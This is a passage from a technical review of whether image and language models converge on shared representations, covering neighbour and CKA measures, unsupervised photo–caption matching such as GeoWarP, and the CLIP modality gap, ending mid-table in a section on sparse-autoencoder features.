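*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* reaches a different conclusion with better captions. It compares 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. On the Wikipedia pictures, the correlation between a language model's general knowledge and its agreement with DINOv3 was 0.46. On pictures with long, careful descriptions written by people, the correlation was 0.66 for general knowledge and 0.73 for science questions. Arithmetic showed no clear correlation. When a language model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, the correlation for general knowledge was still 0.59, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length.

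Koepke and colleagues could still be right about the newest models. The 21 language models include old and weak ones, such as the BLOOMZ family, so the correlation could be positive even if agreement levelled off among the best. A better check would be to fit a line to old models and test it on new ones, but nobody seems to have done this with the careful descriptions yet.

Both studies also used one image model at a time, and Koepke and colleagues left improving the image and language models together to future work. An image model that doesn't improve could limit the agreement, although agreement levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

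### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure that uses only the identity of neighbours with global measures that also depend on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison mixes up two possibilities. Models might fail to converge globally, or they might fail to converge on distances at any scale.

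To separate the two, You et al. needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. A tree for 1,024 pictures has 1,023 links. They built one tree from the image model and another from the language model, then calculated the share of links that appeared in both.

The study used the same 1,024 pictures and 204 pairs of models as Gröger and colleagues, and calibrated every score. All 204 pairs shared more links than expected by chance, and larger models generally shared more. The rank correlation between this measure and the neighbour score was 0.968, so pairs that agreed more on neighbours also tended to agree more on the tree.

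This is weaker evidence of global agreement than it may seem. The tree always links each item to its single nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are between nearest neighbours. The two measures would be closely related even if the longer links, which join distant groups, matched poorly.

You and colleagues then required distances to match too. They gave each shared neighbour or link a weight

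$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_{\text{img}} - \log d_{\text{txt}}|}{t}\right)$$

where $d_{\text{img}}$ and $d_{\text{txt}}$ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller $t$ is stricter. With $t=0.1$, the neighbour score kept 39.2% of its original value and the tree score 34.9%. With $t=0.01$, they kept 5.8% and 5.5%. The advantage of larger models also shrank as the requirement became stricter.

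The last setting is so strict that a link whose length differs by 5% between the models gets a weight of less than 0.01. You and colleagues' main results don't compare image models with each other or language models with each other, so it's unclear how much of the loss is specific to images and text. The weaker advantage of larger models is more informative, because strictness alone would lower every score but wouldn't necessarily weaken that advantage. The local and global scores fell together, so whether a score compares identities or distances seems to matter more than whether it is local or global.

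### Where the studies conflict

Much of the dispute is about what "local" and "global" mean. Gröger and colleagues call ten neighbours out of 1,024 local, whereas Koepke and colleagues call them coarse because they make up 1% of the collection. The two groups' measurements agree where they overlap. A calibrated neighbour score stays above chance at this scale, and Gröger and colleagues never tested a finer scale. Neither did You and colleagues, so their result doesn't contradict the fall among 15 million pictures.

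The findings on CKA are also compatible, because one is about how CKA changes with model size and the other is about how high it is. Gröger and colleagues used short, often uninformative Wikipedia captions and found that calibrated CKA rises much less with model size than raw CKA does. Koepke and colleagues found that calibrated CKA is high when captions are detailed.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* supports the idea that agreement is mostly coarse. It sorted items into clusters and found that models agreed much better on how the cluster centres were arranged than on how items were arranged within each cluster.

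*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares how small changes to hidden states affect the outputs of language and vision models, and reports that the two kinds of model agree approximately up to a rotation. Two models could agree in this way even if the same item has different nearest neighbours in each, so the result doesn't contradict Koepke and colleagues. It is more relevant to whether one model could use another's hidden states.

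The main dispute is whether agreement still rises with the newest language models. Researchers also interpret the results differently. Huh and colleagues see partial agreement as a stage on the way to a common representation. Koepke and colleagues see overlapping but separate worlds, and doubt that image and language models will ever agree on the details.

### Would two languages do better?

No published study appears to have run the same test on two languages, so it is unclear whether the fall from 0.135 to 0.008 sets images apart from languages. Koepke and colleagues gave both of their language models the same English captions. A fair comparison would give an English model a large set of sentences and a Finnish model their translations, then check whether each sentence still has the same neighbours in both models as the set grows.

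Zhou and colleagues compared their single-language models using CKA, which reflects mostly coarse structure. Their average for translations was 0.78, or about 0.73 when rescaled roughly as in calibration. On the Wikipedia pictures, Koepke and colleagues' calibrated CKA between images and text rose from 0.66 with the shortest Gemini captions to 0.82 with longer ones. At this coarse level, images may therefore match detailed descriptions about as well as one language matches another. The comparison is rough because Koepke and colleagues used another version of CKA and chose the best layers, while Zhou and colleagues used the last layers.

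After Zhou and colleagues' rotation, the nearest state usually belonged to the correct translation. This would be unlikely if the two models shared only broad topics, so they may share finer structure too. But the rotation was fitted on translations, and the test used far fewer candidates than 15 million.

There is also reason to expect agreement between languages to fall somewhat in a very dense collection of sentences. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* assumes that languages share the abstract levels of their structure but differ at the surface, and it reproduces the known similarities between translations using artificial languages built this way. In a very dense collection, the nearest sentences may differ mainly in wording, where two languages have least in common. No one will know how much of the fall for images is specific to images until someone measures the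 fall between languages.

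## Matching image and text models without paired examples

Researchers can build a bilingual dictionary without any translations by comparing how two languages arrange their words. The same approach works for photos and captions, but it usually only narrows the search to captions near the right one. This is a harder test than CKA or the neighbour score, which use known pairs, because the method has to find the pairs itself.

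### Dictionaries from the shape of two languages

The idea comes from older models that give each word a single fixed vector, based on the words that usually appear near it. In *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013) mapped one language's word vectors onto another's with a single linear map. Between English and Spanish, the correct translation was among the five nearest words almost 90% of the time. But they still needed a starting dictionary of about 5,000 known word pairs to fit the map.

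In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) matched word vectors across languages without a starting dictionary. They trained a small network to distinguish rotated English vectors from those of another language, such as Spanish, and adjusted the rotation until the network could no longer do so. They then used pairs of words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary and refitted the rotation on it. The table shows how often the first guess was correct when translating from English, choosing from 200,000 words.

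| Target language | Map fitted on 5,000 word pairs | No word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4% | 81.7% |
| French | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| German | 73.5% | 74.0% |
| Russian | 51.7% | 44.0% |
| Chinese | 42.7% | 32.5% |
| Esperanto | 29.3% | 28.2% |

For the three closest languages, the dictionary made no real difference. For Russian and Chinese it helped, but accuracy was low even with it, so most of the drop seems to come from differences between the languages' word spaces. (Esperanto scored low partly because its test dictionary ignored words with several meanings.)

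Accuracy also depends on the training text. For English and Italian, accuracy without a dictionary was 66.2% with vectors trained on Wikipedia but 45.1% with vectors trained on general web pages. Conneau and colleagues suspect that words occur together in similar ways in different language editions of Wikipedia.

Their method failed on Finnish when trained on general web text. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, ran it ten times, and the best run translated 1.6% of words correctly. They looked for a better starting point. For each word, they listed its similarities to all other words in the same language, sorted from highest to lowest. Sorting removes the words' identities, so lists from different languages become comparable. For example, the list for "two" looks much more like the one for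 the Italian *due* ("two") than the one for *cane* ("dog").

Matching the sorted lists gave an English–Italian dictionary that was only 0.52% correct, but this was enough to fit a rough rotation, use it to build a better dictionary, and repeat. For Finnish, this method succeeded in all ten runs and averaged 32.6% accuracy, almost the same as the best method with a 5,000-word dictionary (32.9%). Without the sorted lists, accuracy was practically zero for every language tested. The earlier failure on Finnish therefore came from the search method, so a failed match doesn't prove that two spaces have nothing in common.

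Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that matching two languages' word vectors without a dictionary works much worse when the vectors were trained on text from different domains or with different algorithms. An image model and a language model nearly always differ in both respects.

### Ten categories at a time

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, started by matching whole categories from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes. For each category, they computed two averages, one of an image model's vectors for the photos and one of a language model's vectors for several phrases naming the category. They then looked for the matching between image and text averages that best preserved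 the similarities between categories.

Ten categories allow 3,628,800 matchings, few enough for a computer to check them all. A random matching gets 10% of the categories right on average. The best matching between DINOv2, the image encoder trained without captions, and one language model was 80% correct. It was 100% correct on a version of the test with sharper photos and another language model.

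The results for larger sets are harder to interpret because the researchers used the correct matching to choose the categories. They started with collections of 100 categories and picked subsets on which the image and language models already agreed. Accuracy was high for small subsets and fell as the subsets grew. The method can therefore match some sets of categories, but it may not work on a typical set.

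Averaging over a category also requires labels for the photos. When Schnaus and colleagues replaced the labelled categories with groups found by a clustering algorithm, the method correctly named 27% to 51% of the CIFAR-10 photos, depending on the models.

### From clusters to a rotation

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, from October 2026, introduces a method called GeoWarP that matches individual photos and captions. The photos come from one half of a collection and the captions from the other half, so no photo's own caption is among them. The method has four steps:

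1. Take 10,000 photos and 10,000 captions at random, and sort each set into 30 clusters of similar items.
2. Match the photo clusters to the caption clusters so that the similarities between clusters agree as well as possible. Repeat both steps 30 times with new samples and average the results.
3. Use the averaged match to give each photo a provisional caption, and fit a rotation to these pairs.
4. Rotate the photos, match them to captions again, refit the rotation, and repeat this 100 times with new samples.

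The second step is the least obvious, because the clusters have no names. Suppose there are three photo clusters: 1 (dogs), 2 (horses) and 3 (cars). The similarity is 0.6 between 1 and 2, 0.1 between 1 and 3, and 0.3 between 2 and 3. The caption clusters are A (cars), B (dogs) and C (horses), with similarities of 0.1 between A and B, 0.2 between A and C, and 0.5 between B and C. To score a matching, multiply each similarity between photo clusters by the similarity between their partners, and add up the products:

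| Partners of 1, 2 and 3 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B, C, A (correct) | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.37 |
| C, B, A | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.35 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.28 |
| A, B, C | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.23 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 | 0.20 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.17 |

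The correct matching scores highest, but only narrowly. The second-best matching swaps dogs and horses, and it would score highest if the captions placed dogs closer to cars than horses are. GeoWarP maximises CKA, which also centres the similarities first, but that doesn't change the ranking of the six matchings here.

Thirty clusters can be matched in more than $10^{32}$ ways, so the researchers use an approximate search. The quality of that search mattered more than any other design choice, much as the starting point did for Finnish.

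The third and fourth steps are about one sum,

$$\sum_i (W x_i)\cdot y_{m(i)}$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of photo $i$, $W$ is the rotation and $y_{m(i)}$ is the vector of the caption currently matched to the photo. GeoWarP first chooses the matching $m$ that makes the sum as large as possible for the current rotation, then the best rotation for that matching.

### How close the matches are

The main test used seven image models and three language models on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photos with several captions each. The score is the share of wrong candidates that are closer to a photo than its true match is, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. GeoWarP averaged 0.154 across the 21 model pairs.

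Two earlier methods, both developed for matching text models with each other, did worse than GeoWarP. Vec2vec, which trains networks against each other as Conneau and colleagues did, was mostly close to chance on images. Its successor, mini-vec2vec, introduced cluster matching and scored 0.223. CLIP scored 0.0006. In the test of 40,504 photos, GeoWarP ranked about 6,200 wrong candidates ahead of the right one, compared with about 24 for CLIP.

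A method that always found the right third of the captions and then guessed within it would score about 0.167, so on average GeoWarP does little more than sort the photos into three large groups. But its scores vary widely between models. With a mid-sized DINOv2 and the language model Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.020, which is as good as finding the right one of 25 groups and then guessing within it.

Such a coarse match is still enough to recognise some objects. GeoWarP correctly named 47.4% of CIFAR-10 photos on average, without using any labelled photos. The 2025 method had reached 37.3% with one pair of models, and GeoWarP reached 69.1% with the same pair. With 100 categories, GeoWarP's first five guesses included the right name for 30.1% of photos in one collection and 26.5% in another, compared with 5% by chance.

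The researchers also used the rotation to turn captions into pictures, with an image generator trained only on images. To score the pictures, they asked another model questions about what each caption described. The model answered 55% correctly when the researchers fitted the rotation without pairs and 62% when they used 100 pairs. It answered 84% correctly for real photos and 27% for pictures made with an arbitrary map. The pictures made with the rotation often showed the right kind of object and scene but lacked details.

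### What a few pairs add

GeoWarP can also use known pairs, which it keeps fixed while matching the rest. The researchers tested this with DINOv2 and Qwen3-8B, a favourable combination. With up to 20 pairs, GeoWarP's score (lower is better) was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competing method's. With 100 pairs, it was still 3.2 times lower. Most of the other methods needed between 100 and 500 pairs to do as well as GeoWarP did with none, and a simple rotation fitted on 1,000 pairs came close. For these two models, using the shape of the spaces therefore helped about as much as having a few hundred captioned photos, far fewer than the 400 million used to train CLIP.

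### When the method works

CKA predicted success well, explaining 73% of the variation in the scores for images and text, compared with 40% for the neighbour score. Across 14 kinds of data pairs, mostly from the sciences, CKA explained 69%. Pictures of galaxies and their light spectra, for instance, had a CKA of only 0.18, and GeoWarP matched them no better than chance. Søgaard and colleagues also found that, for languages, another measure of similarity between the spaces predicted almost perfectly how well word translation would work.

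Some link between CKA and matching accuracy is expected, because GeoWarP picks the cluster matching with the highest CKA. But a high CKA doesn't guarantee an exact match. Two ways of measuring the same cells had a CKA of 0.90 but a neighbour score of only 0.06, and GeoWarP scored 0.09. Pairs of English text encoders had a lower CKA, 0.66 on average, but a neighbour score of 0.32, and GeoWarP matched them almost perfectly. Exact matches probably depend on fine structure that has little effect on CKA.

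There is also a practical problem. Computing CKA requires pairs, so someone who has none can't tell in advance whether the method will work.

### Convergence or partial overlap

These results support convergence more directly than a similarity score does. Nobody connected the models or gave the method any matched photos and captions, and a rotation can't create structure that the models lack. If the models arranged images and text in unrelated ways, the score here would be 0.5.

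The match is coarse, which supports the opposite view, that images and text agree only on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues objected that earlier matching without pairs worked only in restricted settings, such as collections of 100 categories. GeoWarP partly answers this objection by working on tens of thousands of individual photos, but it typically ranks thousands of wrong captions above the right one. In another experiment in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, removing the differences among very similar items from one of the two spaces hardly changed its agreement with the other, which also fits this view.

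A few known pairs help, so a better search could improve the match somewhat, though probably not by as much as it did for Finnish. The same method matched English text encoders with each other almost perfectly, so most of the remaining error probably comes from the image and text spaces themselves.

The choice of text also weakens the evidence for convergence, because captions describe visible scenes and most writing does not. One of the three language models had learned from MS COCO captions, though not from the photos. When the researchers generated pictures with a text encoder that had not seen these captions, the share of correct answers without paired examples fell from 55% to 42%, still well above the 25% for an arbitrary map.

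### A fair comparison with languages

Zhou and colleagues' match between languages is not a fair comparison for GeoWarP's coarse result, because they used translations to fit their rotation and GeoWarP used no pairs. The near-perfect result for text encoders is not either, because both encoders received English. Word translation without a dictionary is closer, but it deals with single words and uses the same algorithm to produce the vectors in both languages.

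A matched test would need photos with English and Finnish captions written independently, so that neither caption copies the other's choice of details. It would use an English model, a Finnish model and an image model, all trained separately and without captioned images. GeoWarP would then match English captions with Finnish ones, and photos with English captions, using the same number of items and the same score. A second round would fit a rotation on 4,000 known pairs in both cases, as Zhou and colleagues did.

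If English and Finnish also scored around 0.15 without pairs, the coarse match would not be specific to images. If they scored close to 0, images would share much less of their fine structure with text than languages share with each other. No one appears to have published such a test.

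## The modality gap between image and text embeddings

Unlike the models in the matching experiments, CLIP's image and text encoders were trained together to put each photo near its caption. Even so, photos and captions form two separate clouds in the resulting space. Much of this modality gap is a constant offset between the clouds, which can be large even if everything within them matches, so the gap alone is not strong evidence that images and text share little.

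### One space for photos and captions

CLIP's vectors all have length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. Its training loss, a contrastive loss, pulls each photo towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the batch, but never compares two photos or two captions. Before comparing similarities, the loss divides them by a number called the temperature. A low temperature makes small differences count for more, and CLIP's ended up at 0.01.

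CLIP classifies a photo by comparing it with one text per category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picking the most similar one. It finds a photo's caption the same way, from a list of captions.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, described the gap and gave it its name. They took $n$ = 5,000 photos with vectors $x_i$ and captions with vectors $y_i$, and subtracted one average from the other:

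$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i$$

For CLIP, the length of $\Delta$ was 0.82, out of a maximum of 2. The same separation appeared in models that match text with videos or medical images, and in one for amino-acid sequences.

### Why an offset can be harmless

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The first separates dogs from cars, and the second separates photos from words. A photo of a dog is (0.6, 0.8) and a photo of a car is (−0.6, 0.8), while the word "dog" is (0.6, −0.8) and the word "car" is (−0.6, −0.8). The average photo is (0, 0.8) and the average word is (0, −0.8), so the gap is (0, 1.6). The table shows how similar three items are to the dog photo, before and after adding the gap to both words.

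| Item | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Word "dog" | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| Word "car" | −1.00 | 0.28 |
| Photo of a car | 0.28 | 0.28 |

In a search among the words, "dog" comes first both times, because both similarities rise by 1.28. The same holds for any image $x$, any texts $y_j$ and any constant vector $c$:

$$x\cdot(y_j + c) = x\cdot y_j + x\cdot c$$

The last term is the same for every text, so it can't change their order. But when a search covers both words and photos, the gap badly distorts the ranking. Before the shift, the photo of a dog matches the photo of a car better than it matches the word "dog".

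The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if the vectors aren't rescaled afterwards. Adding (1, 1) to both words gives "dog" a score of 1.12 and "car" 0.40, but rescaling the shifted vectors to length 1 changes these scores to 0.69 and 0.89, which puts "car" first. Shifting the photo instead of the texts can also change the ranking, because it changes each score by $c\cdot y_j$, which can differ from text to text.

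In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for searches by distance. Moving all the candidates by the same vector leaves every nearest neighbour unchanged if the vector is at right angles to all the differences between candidates. The gap in real models only nearly meets this condition, so the researchers first remove the part that violates it.

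In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) used versions of CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model from Google, to search mixed collections of photos and captions for the counterpart of a given item. They scored the rankings from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.0002, because items of the same modality as the query filled the top places. It was this low partly because only counterparts in the other modality counted as correct. A single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and text embeddings. Removing it raised the average score to 0.216, while removing random directions changed nothing.

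A gap alone therefore doesn't show that images and text don't share meaning. The earlier comparisons of separately trained models couldn't have detected a gap, because CKA subtracts each model's average first and the neighbour score never compares a photo directly with a caption. But the clouds differ in more than their offset. After Sharma and Saxena subtracted each modality's full average, the two distributions still differed in 21 of 23 tests.

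### Where the gap comes from

Image and text encoders produce separate groups of embeddings even before training. Liang and colleagues found that pairs of vectors from an untrained image network had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, so the vectors lay in a narrow cone. Each of 25 random initializations produced a different cone, even from the same data.

To see how much this matters, they trained two versions of CLIP from scratch on MS COCO. The first started with a gap of 1.19 and ended with 1.30. For the second, they used an orthogonal map to reduce the starting gap to 0.04, and the model ended with a gap of 0.75. So the cones contribute to the final gap, but training produces a gap even without them. Schrodi and colleagues also saw a gap emerge in models that started with none.

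*On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) also removed the difference in modality by using two image encoders. The encoders started with the same weights and received differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, their average vectors ended up 0.75 apart, and a simple classifier always identified which encoder a vector came from. At temperatures of 0.09 and above, the distance was about 0.07, and at high temperatures the classifier did no better than chance.

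Their explanation is that the gap makes mistakes cheaper. Suppose that a photo has a similarity of 0.28 with its own caption and 0.30 with the only other caption. The photo's loss is then

$$\log\left(1 + e^{(0.30-0.28)/T}\right)$$

where $T$ is the temperature. At 0.01 this is 2.13, and halving the difference between the two similarities lowers it to 1.31. At a temperature of 1, halving the difference lowers the loss only from 0.703 to 0.698. If a model can't avoid such mistakes, a low temperature favours making all captions about equally similar to the photo. The captions then form a tight cluster at some distance from it.

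Mismatched pairs in the training data make mistakes unavoidable. Liang and colleagues simulated six image–text pairs on a sphere and swapped the partners in two of them. At a low temperature, moving the texts towards the images raised the loss, but it no longer did so when they undid the swap. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) reviews the causes of the gap and cites work by Yaras and colleagues that also points to mismatched pairs and a learned temperature. Schrodi and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits showed that incomplete captions have a similar effect.

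Mistakes can't explain every case, though. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, gave two image encoders identical photos, removed the initial offset between them and trained them until the loss reached zero. A linear classifier could still separate the two encoders' vectors perfectly, although their averages were only 0.06 apart. Too little training, another proposed cause, can't explain this separation either. The same loss did close the gap between photos and captions in a space of only three dimensions.

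Chowers and colleagues show how an offset between image and text embeddings can remain even when the model matches every photo to its caption. The loss is close to zero once each photo is clearly closer to its own caption than to any other, so further training hardly moves the two sets of embeddings together. When training starts from two tight, distant clusters, it first removes the variation along the gap and then aligns the embeddings in all other directions.

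Researchers disagree about whether the cones cause the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) proves that the gap vanishes when the loss is as low as possible, even if each modality has to stay within a cone. According to the paper, the gap remains only if the two modalities have collapsed into different subspaces. Chowers and colleagues found a gap in simulations without any such collapse. The two results are compatible because the proof applies to the best possible arrangement of the embeddings, while the simulations show the arrangement that training actually reaches.

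The evidence best supports a combination of causes. Random initialization places image and text embeddings apart, and training with a contrastive loss at a low temperature does little to close the gap and sometimes widens it. Neither cause depends on a difference between images and text.

### What closing the gap does

Different studies have found that closing the gap helps, hurts or makes no difference. Sharma and Saxena trace much of the disagreement to methods that sound alike but have different effects. They compared four methods on the same models, and the table shows the average changes. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, and the two search scores run from 0 to 1.

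| Change to the vectors | Classification | Photo–caption search | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average offset along the gap direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete the gap direction | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete it and rescale to length 1 | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Subtract each modality's full average and rescale | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

The loss of accuracy in the first row is consistent with the arithmetic above, because in this test Sharma and Saxena shifted the photos and left the category texts in place. The shift changed 27% of the predictions; 7.8% of all answers went from right to wrong, and 5.8% went from wrong to right. The third row shows the loss caused by rescaling. Deleting a direction shortens some vectors more than others, so rescaling boosts some candidates unfairly. A correction calculated from the vectors' geometry recovered 95%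 of this loss in photo–caption search.

Chowers and colleagues moved only the candidates, at right angles to the differences between them, and accuracy stayed the same, as their proof predicts. Closing the gap did make predictions change less often when the researchers added noise to the text vectors or stored all vectors with less precision. Noise slightly tilts the boundary between two categories, and the tilt matters more for photos far from the texts, much as a small error in aim matters more at a distance. Closing the gap also made answers to questions about images more accurate when the researchers reworded the answer options.

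Changing the training is another way to close the gap. Mager and colleagues swapped the image and text vectors of some pairs in each batch, so that the loss also compared photos with photos and captions with captions. They fine-tuned CLIP on MS COCO with this method and three others:

| Training | Distance between averages | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
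| Standard, high temperature | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Extra penalties | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| 1% of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| 50% of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

The size of the gap is a poor guide to how well a model works. The third and fourth rows have the same gap but differ by more than ten points on ImageNet, and the row with the smallest gap has the worst results. The extra penalties come from Fahim and colleagues, who reported that the penalties improved classification, but in smaller spaces of at most 128 dimensions.

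Other studies also show no simple relationship between gap size and performance. Liang and colleagues got the best accuracy on one set of small photos by widening CLIP's gap, and on satellite images by narrowing it. In *Fill the Gap*, Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025) report benefits from reducing the gap. *Gramian Multimodal Representation Learning and Alignment* (2024) describes a model for video, text and audio that has larger gaps than an earlier model and performs better.

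In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) joined each image vector to its text vector and trained a linear classifier on the combined vectors. Partly closing the gap improved predictions on both medical and everyday data, but closing it completely was sometimes slightly worse. A linear classifier can normally compensate for a constant shift, so the improvement probably came from the rescaling after the shift or from easier training.

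### Measures that follow retrieval

The distance between averages ignores which photo belongs to which caption. This is clear from splitting the average squared distance between partners into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i - y_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert x_i - y_i - \Delta\rVert^2$$

The gap has two parts: a constant offset, and the distance that remains between each image and its caption once the offset is removed. In *UOT-GAP*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a total of 1.36 for 1,000 captioned photos in CLIP, with each part contributing 0.68. When they shuffled the captions, the offset stayed at 0.68 and the second part rose to 0.97, while the share of photos whose own caption ranked first fell from 55.9% to 0.3%.

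Yang and colleagues propose a measure that compares the distance between photos and their own captions with the distance in the best loose matching of all photos to all captions. They shortened, thinned out or shuffled the captions and checked which measures worsened along with retrieval. The average rank correlation with retrieval was 0.97 for the new measure, 0.85 for the distance between photos and their own captions alone, and 0.39 for the distance between the average photo and caption embeddings. Each correlation rests on only six versions of the captions, including the shuffled one, and shuffling can't change the distance between averages.

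They also tried to improve retrieval directly. Shifting the averages together lowered the share of correct first choices from 55.9% to 35.6%, whereas an orthogonal map raised it to 82.9%. If the map was fitted on the same 1,000 pairs used to test it, the 82.9% is too high. The drop after shifting the averages is much larger than the 0.014 that Sharma and Saxena measured for a similar shift, so the details of the method evidently matter.

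The size of the encoders affects how close paired image and text embeddings are. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026) trained 60 CLIP models with different combinations of image and text encoders. For most image encoders, performance on new tasks rose and then fell as the text encoder grew. With a standard-size image encoder, the average score over three training runs was 38.4% with a 37-million-parameter text encoder and 37.6% with a 145-million-parameter one.

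Larger text encoders spread the vectors more evenly through the space but moved photos away from their captions. Together, the distance between photos and their captions and the evenness of the image vectors predicted 81% to 88% of the variation in performance between models left out of the fit. Neither measure was a good predictor alone. Closeness isn't enough to make a joint space useful, since a model that gave every photo and caption the same vector would have no gap but be useless.

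### Offsets between languages

Languages are offset from each other too. In a multilingual model, the average hidden state for English text differs from that for Finnish text. Researchers can subtract these averages or, as Leino and Tiedemann did, add a steering vector that points from one language to the other.

Images and text can share concepts despite such an offset. The gap that Chowers and colleagues derive lies at right angles to the directions in which the items differ, and Dumas and colleagues suggested the same form for languages.

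The closest thing to a direct comparison involves speech. In *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave three models the same sentences as text and as speech in 30 languages. In two of the models, Seamless and SALMONN, a written sentence was almost always more similar to its written translation in the closest other language than to its spoken version. In the third, SONAR, which was trained to align both languages and modalities, a written sentence was usually most similar to its spoken version.

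This comparison favours languages, because it uses the best of 29 translations for each sentence. The similarity score that Lee and colleagues used detects differences in arrangement but not offsets, because adding a constant vector doesn't change it. So for these two models, speech and text seem to differ by more than an offset, and by more than closely related written languages do.

No published study appears to report both the average offset between languages and the average offset between images and text in the same model, so it is unclear which is larger. The two offsets look similar in kind, since each can be mostly a shift in one direction that leaves the concepts intact. However, CLIP's gap comes in large part from its two encoders and contrastive loss, whereas a multilingual model processes all its languages in one network. The offsets also differ in practice, because a control vector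 can switch a model's output from English to Finnish, but a model that produces only text has no image output to switch to.

A fair test would pass photos, English captions and their Finnish translations through one model. Researchers would divide each offset between groups by the typical spread within a group, then subtract each group's average from its embeddings and check how well a classifier could still tell the groups apart. If it separated photos from English text much better than Finnish from English, the gap between images and text would differ from the gap between languages in more than size.

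### Models without a contrastive loss

An offset doesn't require a contrastive loss, since Liang and colleagues found one between encoders that had not been trained. Lee and colleagues also found differences between modalities in Seamless and SALMONN, neither of which was trained to bring matching pairs together. The size of the average offset for images is still an open question in models that learn only by predicting text, and Sharma and Saxena caution that their account doesn't extend to such models.

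The gap in CLIP's joint space doesn't show whether there is a gap between image and text states inside a language model that takes images as input. Models like LLaVA reuse only the image encoder, and the projector can add or remove a constant offset before the image features reach the language model.

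## Image features and text features in joint embedding spaces

When researchers use an autoencoder to break the embeddings of models like CLIP into individual features, most of the activity comes from features that respond only to images or only to text. Part of this split comes from the method, because modest changes to the autoencoder produce many more features that respond to both. Even with these changes, a concept often has similar but not identical directions in the two modalities.

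### A neuron for Spider-Man

The first well-known candidates for shared features in CLIP were single neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described one that responds to photos of Spider-Man, comic drawings of him and images of the word "spider". They compared it to a neuron in a human brain that responded to photos and drawings of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name. A face neuron in an older image classifier barely responded to drawn faces.

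The Spider-Man neuron is in CLIP's image encoder, so it receives the word "spider" as pixels. The text encoder is a separate network, so text typed into it can't activate this neuron. Photos, drawings and pictures of writing share this feature, but all three are images. Learning to read was also useful for CLIP, since a picture containing the word "spider" probably often has a caption with the same word. Goh and colleagues confirmed that writing in an image can cause CLIP to misidentify what the image shows.

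### Features that favour one modality

Researchers looking for features shared with actual text have to compare the two encoders' outputs. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings from MS COCO for each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. These autoencoders limit how many features can be active instead of penalising total activity.

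The modality score is the share of a feature's average activity that comes from images:

$$m_i = \frac{\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{img}}}{\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{img}} + \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{txt}}}$$

A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, 0 means that only text does, and 0.5 means that both do so equally. The bridge score is for a pair of features. It multiplies how strongly feature $i$ on a photo and feature $j$ on its caption are active together, on average, by the similarity of their directions:

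$$B_{ij} = \overline{z_i^{\,\text{img}}\, z_j^{\,\text{txt}}} \times (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

This example uses two invented dog features, P (mostly for photos) and T (for text), and four photos with captions. The table shows how active each feature is.

| Pair | P on photo | P on caption | T on photo | T on caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
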